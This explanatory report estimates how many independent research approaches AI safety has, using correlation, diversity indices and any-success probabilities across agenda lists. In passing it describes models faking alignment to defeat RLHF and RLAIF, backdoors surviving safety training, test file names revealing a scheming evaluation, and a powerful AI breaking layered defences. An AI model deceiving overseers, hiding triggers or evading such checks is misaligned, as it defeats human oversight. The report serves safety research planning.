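# Estimating how many independent research approaches AI safety has

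## What is being counted, and why dependence matters

AI safety is the field of research that aims to keep AI systems, especially highly capable ones, from causing harm. Its researchers work in agendas, which are named lines of research, each with its own account of how it would make AI systems safe. Agendas produce techniques, methods that a developer could apply to an actual system. Lists of agendas run to dozens of entries, but a funder can count each entry as a separate chance of success only if the agendas are independent. Two agendas that rely on the same claim about the world will both fail if the claim is false, so together they amount to fewer than two separate chances. The effective number of approaches is the number of fully independent approaches that would give the same result, on a stated measure, as the dependent ones that exist.

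### Three engines and seven techniques

An aircraft accident illustrates these terms. On May 5, 1983, a three-engine Eastern Air Lines jet carrying 172 people left Miami for Nassau. A warning light showed low oil pressure in one engine, so the captain shut it down and turned back. Then the lights for the other two engines came on, and all three oil gauges read zero. The crew radioed that the gauges must be faulty, because the chance of all three engines losing their oil was "almost nil". The captain later put it at "one in millions". Both running engines then failed, five minutes apart, and the aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the engine they had shut down first. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traced the oil loss to overnight maintenance, during which mechanics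 had fitted a small magnetic plug to each engine's oil system without its rubber seals.

The engines stand for techniques. All three depended on the assumption that the mechanics had fitted the seals. The missing seals were a failure mode, a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. The faulty maintenance was a common cause, a single fact that makes several things fail together. The crew's reasoning was understandable, because the NTSB found that engines of this type had lost oil in 12 earlier incidents in under two years, and eight of those had ended with the shutdown of one engine. But the crew couldn't use a record of single failures to estimate the chance that all three engines would fail together.

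In AI safety, Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied the same kind of analysis to seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's judgements of a system's outputs and uses it to steer the system towards outputs that people prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements those human judgements with judgements that an AI makes under a written set of principles.
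- Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the imperfect supervision of a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will outperform its teacher.
- AI debate has two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge and rewards the winner, on the premise that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood.
- Representation engineering finds the patterns of internal activity that go with a concept such as honesty, and alters them to change behaviour.
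- Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains observations and answers questions with explicit uncertainty, and does not pursue goals in the world.
- Iterated amplification has a human split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains the combined competence back into those AIs, and repeats the cycle.

RLHF and debate both assume that checking a piece of work is easier than doing it. If that is false, RLHF is in trouble, since a rater who cannot tell whether a statement is true cannot reward true statements. Debate uses a different procedure, but it also needs a human who can tell which of two highly capable systems is being honest. A funder who backs both in case one fails is therefore less protected than if the two approaches failed independently. On Dung and Mai's analysis, representation engineering does not need this assumption.

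These seven are all interventions in training or design. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, but say these are promising additions because they are so different from the seven.

### Why independence is tempting

Defence in depth means having several protections, so that safety survives the failure of some of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack gets through all of them is the product of the probabilities that each layer misses it. When those probabilities are small, each added layer greatly reduces the chance that an attack succeeds.

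Dung and Mai compare one technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1, where harm requires all ten to fail. If the ten are independent, the probability that they all fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each fails exactly when the others do, the probability is 0.1, ten times that of the single technique failing.

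Real safeguards will fall somewhere between these extremes, but even a little dependence removes nearly all of the benefit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls two failures A and B dependent when P(A and B) differs from P(A) × P(B). Its *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) warns that the joint probability is often, though not always, higher than the product. The engineering course notes *Common Cause (i.e., Dependent) Failures* approximate the joint probability as the product of the separate probabilities plus the probability of the common cause.

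The same reasoning applies to the ten safeguards (the arithmetic is this reference's own). Suppose one condition, with probability 0.01, defeats all ten at once, and each safeguard still fails with probability 0.1 overall. Outside that condition, each one fails independently with probability (0.1 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 1/11. All ten therefore fail with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)^10, which is practically 0.01 because the second term is only about four in a hundred billion. Two independent safeguards would both fail with the same probability, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the effective number of these ten safeguards, measured by joint failure, is two.

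Engineers know this and still multiply failure probabilities as if the parts were independent. Downer (2009) offers a reason in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of aviation regulation. US regulators require that a safety-critical part of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, which no laboratory can test. Multiplication lets engineers calculate very low failure rates without further experiments. If two independent parts each fail with probability 0.0001, both fail with probability 0.00000001. When engineers doubt that parts are independent, they usually have different teams build the backup differently. Downer reports that experiments suggest this helps, but less than full independence would.

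In 2023, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for using many overlapping techniques, rejecting the belief that alignment must have one complete solution and that humanity is doomed without it. He pointed out that engineers rely on safety margins and redundant supports rather than building indestructible bridges, and that computer security usually doesn't rest on provably secure systems. An AI developer could likewise combine methods for giving a system good aims, limiting its capabilities and containing it, so that a misaligned AI would have to get past all of them.

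Millidge thought independence was perhaps the weakest point of his argument. A sufficiently powerful AI might break every layer at once, which would push the correlation between failures to 1. He replied that the AI would not know which defences it faced and could not find out without setting off alarms. He added that many of the defences limit the capability the AI would need to defeat the rest.

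The reply partly works against a deliberate adversary, but it doesn't address the other sort of common cause, the missing seal, where an assumption is simply false and no one is attacking. The adversary's ignorance of the defences is also a shared assumption, and it has become harder to rely on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes plans under which AI agents design the evaluations and help monitor the next generation of models. Such agents would know much about the defences, and they may also leak that knowledge by accident. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that gives a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden objective) a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

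### Three questions about dependence

"These agendas are correlated" can be a claim about research, about deployed systems or about the people doing the judging.

As a claim about research, it concerns whether the programmes will deliver working techniques. RLHF has, in the sense that developers use it routinely. Iterated amplification has not, and Dung and Mai know of no state-of-the-art system trained that way. Programmes can stall together because they depend on the same unsolved problem, or because their researchers all try the same thing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a small measured case, in which teams of AI agents each worked on one alignment failure and converged on a single training method. Across ten runs, the paper sorted every proposed method into one of seven to ten families and computed how evenly the proposals were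 spread across them, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The figure stayed near 0.5. The measure is entropy divided by its maximum, so 0.5 is equivalent to an even spread over the square root of the number of families, or roughly 2.6 to 3.2 families. This conversion is the present report's own, and it is rough because 0.5 is an average over runs.

Deployed techniques can fail at the same time even if every research programme has succeeded. Their timing matters in a way that the timing of research failures does not. The NRC counts a common-cause event only when components fail close enough together to endanger the task, because a shared defect that disables one pump this year and another next year always leaves one pump working. RLHF and RLAIF both succeeded as research, but a model that pretends to be aligned during training could defeat both at once. Dung and Mai cite a similar failure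 in the laboratory, where RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training, even when combined, did not remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

The people judging the research can also share errors. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe two ways an alignment programme can fail without sabotage. Researchers may find no solution and know it, or their work may contain systematic errors that nobody detects, so that they deploy a misaligned system believing it is safe. Several pieces of evidence can all point the wrong way because the studies share assumptions and methods and the human researchers share biases. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the supposed medium of light waves, which nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory forced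 them to drop it. Replacing human judges with AI ones may not help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, cites findings that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as judge favours models that resemble it.

When judges share an error, their estimates for all the techniques are wrong in the same direction, including their estimate of how independent the techniques are. The shared error does not make the techniques themselves fail together. Ten reviewers who agree that two agendas are unrelated may all be making the same mistake, and diversity among the agendas does not correct it.

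### Alternatives and parts

The calculations so far have treated approaches as alternatives, where one success is enough. Dung and Mai use "redundant" in this sense, for techniques that are each meant to be sufficient alone. Alternatives need not operate simultaneously, and Dung and Mai also see value in methods that developers hold in reserve, for example in case systems begin to resist shutdown. This matters because some pairs of approaches cannot be used together. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering all fit the current way of training models, whereas Scientist AI requires new architectures and training methods.

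Other approaches are parts of one solution, and all of them have to work, like a pump and its power supply. Debate and representation engineering are to some extent parts of this kind in the combination that Dung and Mai recommend, because each covers failure modes that the other is exposed to.

Positive correlation makes safety less likely when the approaches are alternatives and more likely when they are parts that must all work. For any two approaches, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), so if the separate probabilities stay fixed, any increase in the chance that both succeed lowers the chance that at least one does by the same amount. The ten safeguards can illustrate this if each now succeeds with probability 0.9 (the reference's own arithmetic). As alternatives, they provide safety with probability 1 − 0.1^10 if independent and 0.9 if perfectly correlated. As parts, they provide it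 with probability 0.9^10, about 0.35, if independent and 0.9 if perfectly correlated.

Dependence can also be negative, which helps when only one agenda needs to succeed. If two agendas depend on opposite answers to the same open question, and each has a 50% chance of success, one of them is certain to succeed. With two independent agendas at the same odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%.

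Some components are alternatives in one respect and parts in another. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Its engines fail independently, each with probability 0.1, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. He concludes that two engines would be safer than four, and this report's own arithmetic supports him. Each engine explodes with probability 0.01 and stops harmlessly with probability 0.09. With two engines, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.99^2 = 0.0199 and the chance that both stop harmlessly is 0.09^2 = 0.0081, for a total of 0.028. With four, the chance of at least one explosion is 1 − 0.99^4 = 0.0394 and the chance that all stop harmlessly is 0.09^4 = 0.00007, for a total of about 0.039. The extra engines are backups for thrust, but the aircraft is destroyed if any one of them explodes.

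Representation engineering may be a component of this sort. Dung and Mai's main worry is that combining it with further training could teach a model to deceive more effectively. If that happens, the technique would not only fail but also weaken the other safeguards, and counting it as an additional safeguard would treat a negative contribution as a positive one.

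## Choosing a definition of the effective number

The same ten approaches can count as three, six or ten, depending on the measure. All the formulas below follow a method that Jost (2006) set out in *Entropy and diversity* for ecologists who count species. The ecologist calculates some quantity for the real collection of species, then finds the number D of equally common species that would give the same value. For research approaches, D is usually the number of fully independent approaches that would give the same value. Jost insists on this conversion because the raw quantities mislead. Sixteen equally common species are twice as diverse as eight in any ordinary sense, but their Shannon entropy (the average number of yes/no questions it takes to identify the species of a randomly drawn specimen) is 4, compared with 3 for eight species.

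This section uses one example for all the formulas. Ten approaches each succeed with probability p = 0.2, and every pair has correlation ρ = 0.25. When outcomes are either success or failure, the correlation is (P(both succeed) − p²) / (p(1 − p)). A correlation of 0.25 therefore means that any two approaches both succeed with probability 0.08, twice the 0.04 that independence would give. The numbers are illustrative, and the arithmetic in this section is this report's own unless a source is cited.

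### Averages

Suppose that n forecasters estimate the same quantity and a decision-maker averages their answers. If each answer has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of k independent answers has error variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the averaging formula:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

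This result goes back to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Their derivation, which Broomell and Budescu retrace in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), is slightly different. It compares how uncertain a decision-maker would remain after consulting n dependent experts and after consulting k independent ones. Both derivations give the same formula because the simple average is the best linear rule when forecasts are equally precise and equally correlated, as *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) notes.

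In the example, k = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.25) = 3.08. Adding more approaches with the same correlation raises k only slightly, because k cannot exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive, and here 1/ρ is 4. A hundred approaches would count as 3.9. Clemen and Winkler described such upper bounds as "remarkably low", and found that the value of consulting more sources can level off well below the value of perfect information. As common sense suggests, the formula counts perfectly correlated approaches as one and N uncorrelated approaches as N. Similarly, in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), many copies of one expert are no more accurate than the original, while N independent experts are N times as accurate as one.

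Real experts are often near the unfavourable end. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year. The mean correlation between forecasters was 0.60. By the averaging formula, the thirteen are equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters, and adding more forecasters with the same mean correlation could not raise that number above about 1.7. Other studies they cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.97 in medicine, economic modelling and sports. These figures need care because they are correlations between forecasts, while the derivation above uses correlations between errors. Two excellent forecasters can have highly correlated forecasts because both track the truth, even if their small errors have nothing in common.

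The averaging formula also assumes that the sources are equally good. Clemen and Winkler's more general version allows for unequal accuracy, but Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) showed in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that it gives bizarre results when the errors are close to being exact combinations of one another. For example, if one forecaster's error is always exactly twice another's, doubling the better forecast and subtracting the worse one recovers the truth perfectly, so two perfectly correlated forecasters count as infinitely many independent ones. Estimates of real correlations aren't reliable enough to justify relying on such a result.

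The averaging formula is the right choice when the quantity of interest is an average, such as a pooled expert estimate or the mean of several measurements of the same quantity. It also suits a funder whose benefit grows in proportion to the share of approaches that succeed, but not one who needs only a single success. In the example, the expected share is 0.2 whatever the correlation, but correlation raises the standard deviation of the share to 0.23, from 0.13 for ten independent approaches.

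### The spread of effort

The inverse Simpson index is a count of how evenly people have spread their effort:

1 / Σp_i²

Here p_i is the share of total effort, in money or researchers, that goes to agenda i, and is unrelated to the success probability p. The sum Σp_i², taken over all agendas, is the chance that two researchers picked at random (with replacement) work on the same agenda. The index is therefore the number of equally large agendas that would give the same chance.

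Ten equally funded approaches score 10, whatever their correlation, because the formula does not include it. If one approach gets 55% of the effort and the other nine get 5% each, the index falls to 1 / (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) = 1/0.325 = 3.08. The averaging formula also gives 3.08 for a correlation of 0.25, but this is a coincidence. Changing the correlation would affect only the averaging formula's result, and changing how effort is divided would affect only the index.

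Jost treats the inverse Simpson index as one of a family of measures in which a parameter q sets how much weight common species get. The measure is the number of species at q = 0, the exponential of the Shannon entropy at q = 1, and the inverse Simpson index at q = 2. Higher values of q give still more weight to the most common species. The uneven budget has an effective number of 10 at q = 0, 5.3 at q = 1 and 3.1 at q = 2. The earlier figure of roughly three method families for the AI agents' proposals used q = 1, and a different q could have given a different number for the same proposals.

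The measures in this family share what Jost calls the doubling property. If an ecologist splits every species into males and females and counts each group as a species, the effective number doubles. For ecologists this shows that the scale is sensible, but it can mislead anyone counting research agendas. If every agenda in a list is split into two with new names, equal budgets and the same assumptions, the inverse Simpson index doubles even though the chances of success have not improved.

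Ecologists have the same complaint about their own indices. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, observe that the usual measures rate six species of barnacle as highly as six dramatically different species. Their remedy is to add a table of similarities. For the case q = 2, the formula is:

1 / Σp_i p_j Z_ij

The sum runs over every ordered pair of agendas, including each agenda with itself. Z_ij is the similarity between agendas i and j, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, so Z_ii is always 1. If every similarity between different agendas is 0, the formula reduces to the inverse Simpson index. If ten equally funded agendas form two groups of five, with similarity 1 within each group and 0 between groups, the formula gives 2. Splitting an agenda into identical halves now leaves the effective number unchanged, because the halves have similarity 1.

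Leinster and Cobbold build the formula from what they call the ordinariness of species i, which is the average similarity between it and a randomly chosen member of the community, Σ_j Z_ij p_j. Averaging ordinariness over the community gives a measure of concentration, and the reciprocal is the diversity. In the example, with Z_ij set to 0.25 for every pair and equal funding, every agenda has ordinariness 0.1 + 9 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.325 and the index is 3.08 again. This time the match with the averaging formula follows from algebra, since with equal shares and one similarity z the index is n / (1 + (n − 1)z). With the uneven budget the index drops to 2.0, because the effort is both concentrated and spent on similar agendas.

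However, using a correlation in place of a similarity is convenient but often a mistake. Leinster and Cobbold let the user choose the similarity, so genetic similarity gives genetic diversity and functional similarity gives functional diversity. For AI safety, the user could choose similarity of method or similarity of assumptions, but neither is the probability that two approaches fail together. Similarity of method would put RLHF (training on human feedback) next to RLAIF (training on AI feedback) and far from debate. Similarity of assumptions would bring RLHF and debate closer together, because both need checking work to be easier than doing it.

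The inverse Simpson index is a good choice for a funder who wants to know whether a budget or a field has become concentrated, and it requires only spending or staffing figures. Leinster and Cobbold's version is better when the categories depend partly on how people name things, as research agendas do. Neither index measures whether an approach works, so ten equally well-funded and completely dissimilar agendas would score 10 even if none had any chance of success.

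### Patterns of variation

Another count starts from the correlation matrix, a table with one row and one column per approach in which each entry is a pairwise correlation and the diagonal entries are 1. The eigenvalues of the matrix, written λ, are the sizes of the separate patterns in which the outcomes vary, and they add up to n. The eigenvalue count is:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

If all n approaches are independent, every eigenvalue is 1 and the count is n. If they are perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is n, the rest are 0, and the count is 1. In the example, one eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25, which corresponds to all ten approaches doing well or badly together, and the other nine are 0.75. The count is 10² / (3.25² + 9 × 0.75²) = 100/15.625 = 6.4.

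The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries in the correlation matrix, so when all the correlations equal ρ, the eigenvalue formula gives an effective number of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²). For ten approaches with a correlation of 0.25, the result is 6.4, more than twice the averaging formula's answer. The result is higher because the eigenvalue formula squares the correlation, reducing 0.25 to 0.0625, which makes moderate dependence look mild.

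Squaring also discards the sign of a correlation, so the eigenvalue count treats a perfect hedge like a duplicate. The earlier pair of agendas that depend on opposite answers to the same question have a correlation of −1, which gives eigenvalues of 2 and 0 and a count of 1. In the averaging formula, their share of successes is always one half and has no variance, so the denominator is 0 and the effective number is infinite.

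Researchers use counts of this kind to describe data with many related measurements. *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field* (Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues, 1999) studied ways to count the independently varying spatial patterns in data that change over time, and climate scientists have applied similar counts to collections of climate models. The eigenvalue count would suit a laboratory that had tested many techniques under many conditions and wanted to know how many distinct patterns of weakness the results contained. Calculating the correlations it needs requires repeated observations, but we can observe only once whether a research agenda delivers a working technique.

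### At least one success

When approaches are alternatives, so that one success is enough, the natural quantity to match is the any-success probability, P_any. With k independent approaches that each succeed with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so P_any = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Solving for k gives the any-success equivalent:

k = ln(1 − P_any) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, P_any is the probability that at least one approach in the real, dependent set succeeds, and k is the number of independent approaches that would give the same probability. Since 1 − P_any is the probability that all the approaches fail, the earlier example used the same measure when it counted ten safeguards with a shared weakness as two, because ln(0.01)/ln(0.1) = 2.

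The same relation applies when geneticists test many markers at once. If each of N independent tests has probability α of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − α)^N. Correlated markers behave like fewer independent tests, so some geneticists estimate an effective N and use it to set their significance thresholds. Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016), in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on ...*, examined whether such methods keep the chance of any false alarm at the intended level.

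P_any, the probability that at least one approach succeeds, depends on more than the pairwise correlations. If the ten approaches were independent and each had a success probability of p = 0.2, P_any would be 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89. With a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.25, it is lower in most realistic cases, but how much lower depends on where the correlation comes from.

Suppose first that all ten approaches depend on the same assumption, which is true with probability 0.5. If it is true, each approach succeeds independently with probability 0.4, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each approach still succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 overall. Any two approaches both succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08, so the correlation is 0.25, as required. P_any is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10), or about 0.50, and the any-success equivalent is ln(0.503)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1.

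The dependence could instead be a matter of degree. In a beta-binomial model, the approaches share an uncertain success probability that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which might be thought of as representing the unknown difficulty of the alignment problem. Given that probability, each approach succeeds or fails independently. A beta distribution with parameters 0.6 and 2.4 has mean 0.6/3 = 0.2 and produces a correlation of 1/(3 + 1) = 0.25. The probability that all ten approaches fail is the product of (2.4 + i)/(3 + i) for i from 0 to 9, or 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.88 × … × 0.95, which is about 0.36. P_any is therefore about 0.64, and the equivalent number of independent approaches is about 4.6.

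The common cause could instead be a breakthrough that makes every approach work. If the breakthrough has a 1 in 17 chance of happening, and without it each approach succeeds independently with probability 0.15, then each approach's overall success probability is again 0.2 and the correlation is again 0.25. But P_any is now 1 − (16/17) × 0.85^10, or about 0.81, which is equivalent to about 7.6 independent approaches.

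| Source of the dependence | P_any, 10 approaches | Any-success equivalent | P_any, 100 approaches | Any-success equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 0.89 | 10 | above 0.99 | 100 |
| Shared breakthrough | 0.81 | 7.6 | above 0.99 | 73 |
| Shared difficulty (beta-binomial) | 0.64 | 4.6 | 0.90 | 10.3 |
| Shared assumption | 0.50 | 3.1 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

The three dependent rows have the same success probabilities and correlation matrices, so with ten approaches the averaging formula gives 3.08 for all of them and the eigenvalue count gives 6.4. The averaging formula is not a reliable shortcut to the any-success equivalent, because 3.08 is very close to that equivalent under a shared assumption but not in the other dependent rows.

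The differences arise from how the success probability changes after the first failure. In all three cases, learning that one approach has failed lowers the success probability of the next from 0.20 to 0.15, because the pairwise correlation is the same. After nine failures, the tenth approach has a success probability of only 0.004 under the shared assumption, because the failures are strong evidence that the assumption is false. Under shared difficulty, the probability is 0.05. Under the shared breakthrough, it is still 0.15, because the first failure rules out the breakthrough and further failures add no information.

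Other patterns of dependence can change the answer even more. With ten approaches, p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.25, P_any can be anything from 0.44 to 1. The minimum occurs if all ten fail with probability 0.56, exactly four succeed with probability 0.20 and exactly five with probability 0.24, with every choice of four or five equally likely. The maximum occurs if exactly one succeeds with probability about 0.578, exactly two with probability 0.35 and all ten with probability about 0.072, so that at least one always succeeds. Both arrangements are contrived and unrealistic for AI safety, but they show that P_any cannot be calculated from p and ρ alone. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, similarly argued that m dependent experts are worth some number k of independent ones, with k no greater than m, but that in some cases an analyst can only put bounds on k.

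Correlations are enough to determine the effective number in one important special case, the multivariate normal distribution. Clemen and Winkler gave this case particular attention because it is tractable and should often be a reasonable approximation for errors in estimates. The approximation doesn't apply to ten outcomes that are each either success or failure, because they don't follow a normal distribution.

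### The ceiling from a shared assumption

In the table's last row, ninety more approaches add practically nothing. If every approach in a set needs the same assumption, which is true with probability a, then P_any cannot exceed a, regardless of how many approaches there are or how good they are. In the example a is 0.5, so the any-success equivalent cannot exceed ln(0.5)/ln(0.8) = 3.1. Under shared difficulty, P_any keeps rising towards 1, but slowly. It takes about a hundred approaches to reach 0.90, which ten independent ones nearly reach.

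The ceiling holds only if the approaches cannot succeed when the assumption is false. If each approach in the example instead succeeds with probability 0.38 when the assumption is true and 0.02 when it is false, the overall success probability is still 0.2 and the correlation falls only to 0.20. With ten approaches, P_any is now 0.59 instead of 0.50, and with a hundred it reaches 0.93, because a hundred small chances add up even when the assumption is false. The result therefore depends heavily on whether "this agenda assumes X" means that the agenda is hopeless without X or merely much harder. If the 2% chances depend on another shared assumption, P_any again has a ceiling, but a higher one.

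Dividing the approaches between assumptions raises the ceiling too. If five of the ten need one assumption and five need another, and the two assumptions are independent and each true with probability 0.5, at least one assumption holds with probability 0.75. P_any for the ten is then 1 − (1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5))², about 0.71, and the equivalent is about 5.5, although the number of approaches and the quality of each have not changed. The value of an eleventh approach therefore depends mainly on which assumptions it needs.

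### Using the any-success equivalent

For AI safety agendas that are meant as alternatives, the any-success equivalent is the best of these definitions. It measures the outcome that a funder of alternatives cares about, distinguishes shared assumptions from shared breakthroughs even when both produce the same correlations, and rises when agendas hedge against each other. For the two agendas that depend on opposite answers, P_any is 1 and the equivalent is infinite. That value is awkward but fair, because no finite set of uncertain, independent approaches could make success certain.

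Its main drawback is that the analyst has to estimate P_any, which nobody can observe. The other formulas look easier to use because their inputs are spending figures, similarity scores or correlations, but when the approaches are alternatives, these formulas leave out the part of the problem that matters. An analyst who has only pairwise correlations should try several plausible sources of dependence, as in the table, and report the range of results.

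Real agendas also differ in their chances of success, while the formula has a single p. Using the average probability for p slightly miscounts them. For example, five independent approaches at 0.3 and five at 0.1 would count as 10.35 rather than 10. This can be avoided by using k = n × ln(1 − P_any) / Σ ln(1 − p_i), where p_i is the success probability of approach i. This version gives exactly n whenever the approaches are independent.

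This effective number is also hard to compare between portfolios whose approaches have different chances of success. Suppose the shared assumption is still true with probability 0.5, but each approach succeeds with probability only 0.1 when the assumption holds, so that p = 0.05. P_any still cannot exceed 0.5, but the ceiling on the effective number rises from 3.1 to ln(0.5)/ln(0.95), or 13.5, because it takes more independent approaches to reach a 50% chance when each one is weaker. Anyone who reports this effective number should report p and P_any beside it, and should compare portfolios by P_any.

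If the approaches are parts of one solution, k should match P_all, the probability that all of them succeed, so the formula becomes k = ln(P_all)/ln(p). A smaller k is better in this case because it is the number of independent hurdles the project must clear. If the ten approaches in the example were parts, they would amount to 6.1 independent hurdles under the shared assumption and 3.4 under shared difficulty.

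## Listing the agendas and what each one assumes

The any-success equivalent depends on which approaches need which assumptions, so the first practical step is to put agendas and assumptions in a table. The table requires a list of agendas and a decision about what counts as one. Uncited counts and arithmetic in this section are this report's own.

### A source list

A convenient list is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a research consultancy's third annual survey of the field. It covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. Most entries have a summary, a theory of change (an account of how the work would lead to safer AI), published critiques, funders, some of the researchers, a rough estimate of full-time staff and a list of papers and posts. Three more fields contain the editors' own best guesses:

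- The general approach is the kind of work involved, which can be engineering, the study of a model's behaviour, the study of the algorithms inside it, or mathematics and philosophy.
- The target case is how difficult a version of the alignment problem the agenda aims to handle.
- The problems addressed are those, from a fixed list of 13, that the agenda would help with if it succeeded.

The editors collected more than 3,000 links from preprints, forums, newsletters and a year of Twitter, filtered and sorted them with language models, and then went through the results by hand. The review includes about 800 links. The editors call it shallow because they are not specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each entry, although they asked 50 safety researchers to quickly check the parts each researcher knew best.

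The review leaves out policy, strategy, misuse and anything that isn't public. Arb Research also admits that it mostly captures work that is clear enough to write a paper about. It could therefore miss independent approaches, because an agenda too new to have papers may be the one whose assumptions nobody else shares. The review also can't show whether the number of approaches is growing. It had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but part of the increase came from a more thorough search.

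The accompanying website, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, has a table of 80 rows. Six of them are AI companies or, in one case, a country (China), and the papers listed under the companies often appear again under the agendas. The other 74 rows are agendas:

| Section of the review | Agendas | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case | None given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box safety (shaping and monitoring behaviour) | 25 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
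| White-box safety (studying a model's internals) | 14 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Evaluations | 12 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Theory | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Using AI to solve the problem | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 74 | 25 | 19 | 18 | 12 |

The average case seems to be the one the review defines as optimistic. In that case, a model's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, training does not give it stable goals of its own, and it is hard for a model to deceive people without practice. In the worst case, power-seeking is widespread, and models deceive people from the start and hide messages in their outputs. The pessimistic case lies between the two.

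The case an agenda targets, average or worst, is the most direct sign of dependence in these data. If the alignment problem turns out to be hard, the 25 average-case agendas may all fall short. The 18 worst-case agendas do not face the same risk if it turns out to be easy, because a method that can handle a deceptive model should usually work on a docile one too.

### Fixing the unit

The *Methodology* of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety uses no single criterion to define an agenda. The editors grouped work by similar methods, similar aims or social ties between researchers. Anthropic's work on circuits, the interacting components inside a model, is a very coherent agenda, whereas iterative alignment, the practice of adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, is enormous and has no leader. The editors split and merged agendas as they went along, and they warn that the taxonomy is specific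 to the year of the review.

This is fine for a reading guide, but it makes the raw count nearly meaningless. If an editor splits one agenda into five, the list grows from 74 to 78 without any new research. Iterative alignment has been split in a similar way, into six entries: pretraining, post-training, using models to improve other models, inoculation prompting, in-context learning and steering. The review gives all six the same theory of change, so they are techniques within one agenda, and counting them as one reduces the total to 69. The twelve evaluation entries are mostly about finding out whether a model is dangerous, which leaves others to make it safe. They are parts of a solution rather than alternatives, so a list of alternatives would have 57 entries. One of those, "other interpretability", is a collection of work that fits nowhere else.

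Merging also hides the fact that the six techniques can still succeed or fail separately when their shared assumptions hold. A merged entry should therefore get a higher success probability than any one of its techniques. If the analyst does this consistently, merging reduces the number of entries without changing P_any.

Staff and paper counts have the same problem, because adding them up would count some people and papers several times. OpenAI's paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* appears four times in the review, once under the company and three times under agendas. The entries for pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability list the same ten researchers and the same estimate of 30 to 60 full-time staff.

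### Krakovna's axes

A list of agendas should also include the assumptions behind each one. Krakovna (2017) made an early list of such assumptions in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. She argued that safety teams should work from different assumptions, so that at least some would be right, and described four axes on which these assumptions differed.

Krakovna's first axis is how similar future AI systems will be to current ones. If future systems use similar algorithms, they will share some safety problems with current ones, and solutions will partly carry over. Researchers who expect this tend to run experiments on current systems, while those who don't tend to reason from first principles or look for alternative designs. Krakovna placed industry researchers closer to the high-similarity end than those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked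 on the mathematical foundations of safe agents.

The other three axes concern how to tackle safety problems:

- Level of abstraction. To give an AI good values, a designer could write down specific ethical constraints or could rely on something much more abstract, such as a procedure for working out what people would want.
- Specified or learned goals. A designer could define a concept such as "low impact" directly or have the system learn it from human feedback.
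- Modularity. A system could be trained as a single whole or built from separately trained parts, some of which check the others.

The entries in the Shallow Review suggest that research agendas in 2026 still differ on how closely future AI will resemble current systems. Iterative alignment assumes that large language models may scale to general AI. High-Actuation Spaces prepares for AI that runs on a different computational substrate, such as one modelled on neurons, to which current ways of reading and steering a model's internals would not transfer. Brainlike-AGI Safety prepares for a form of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet.

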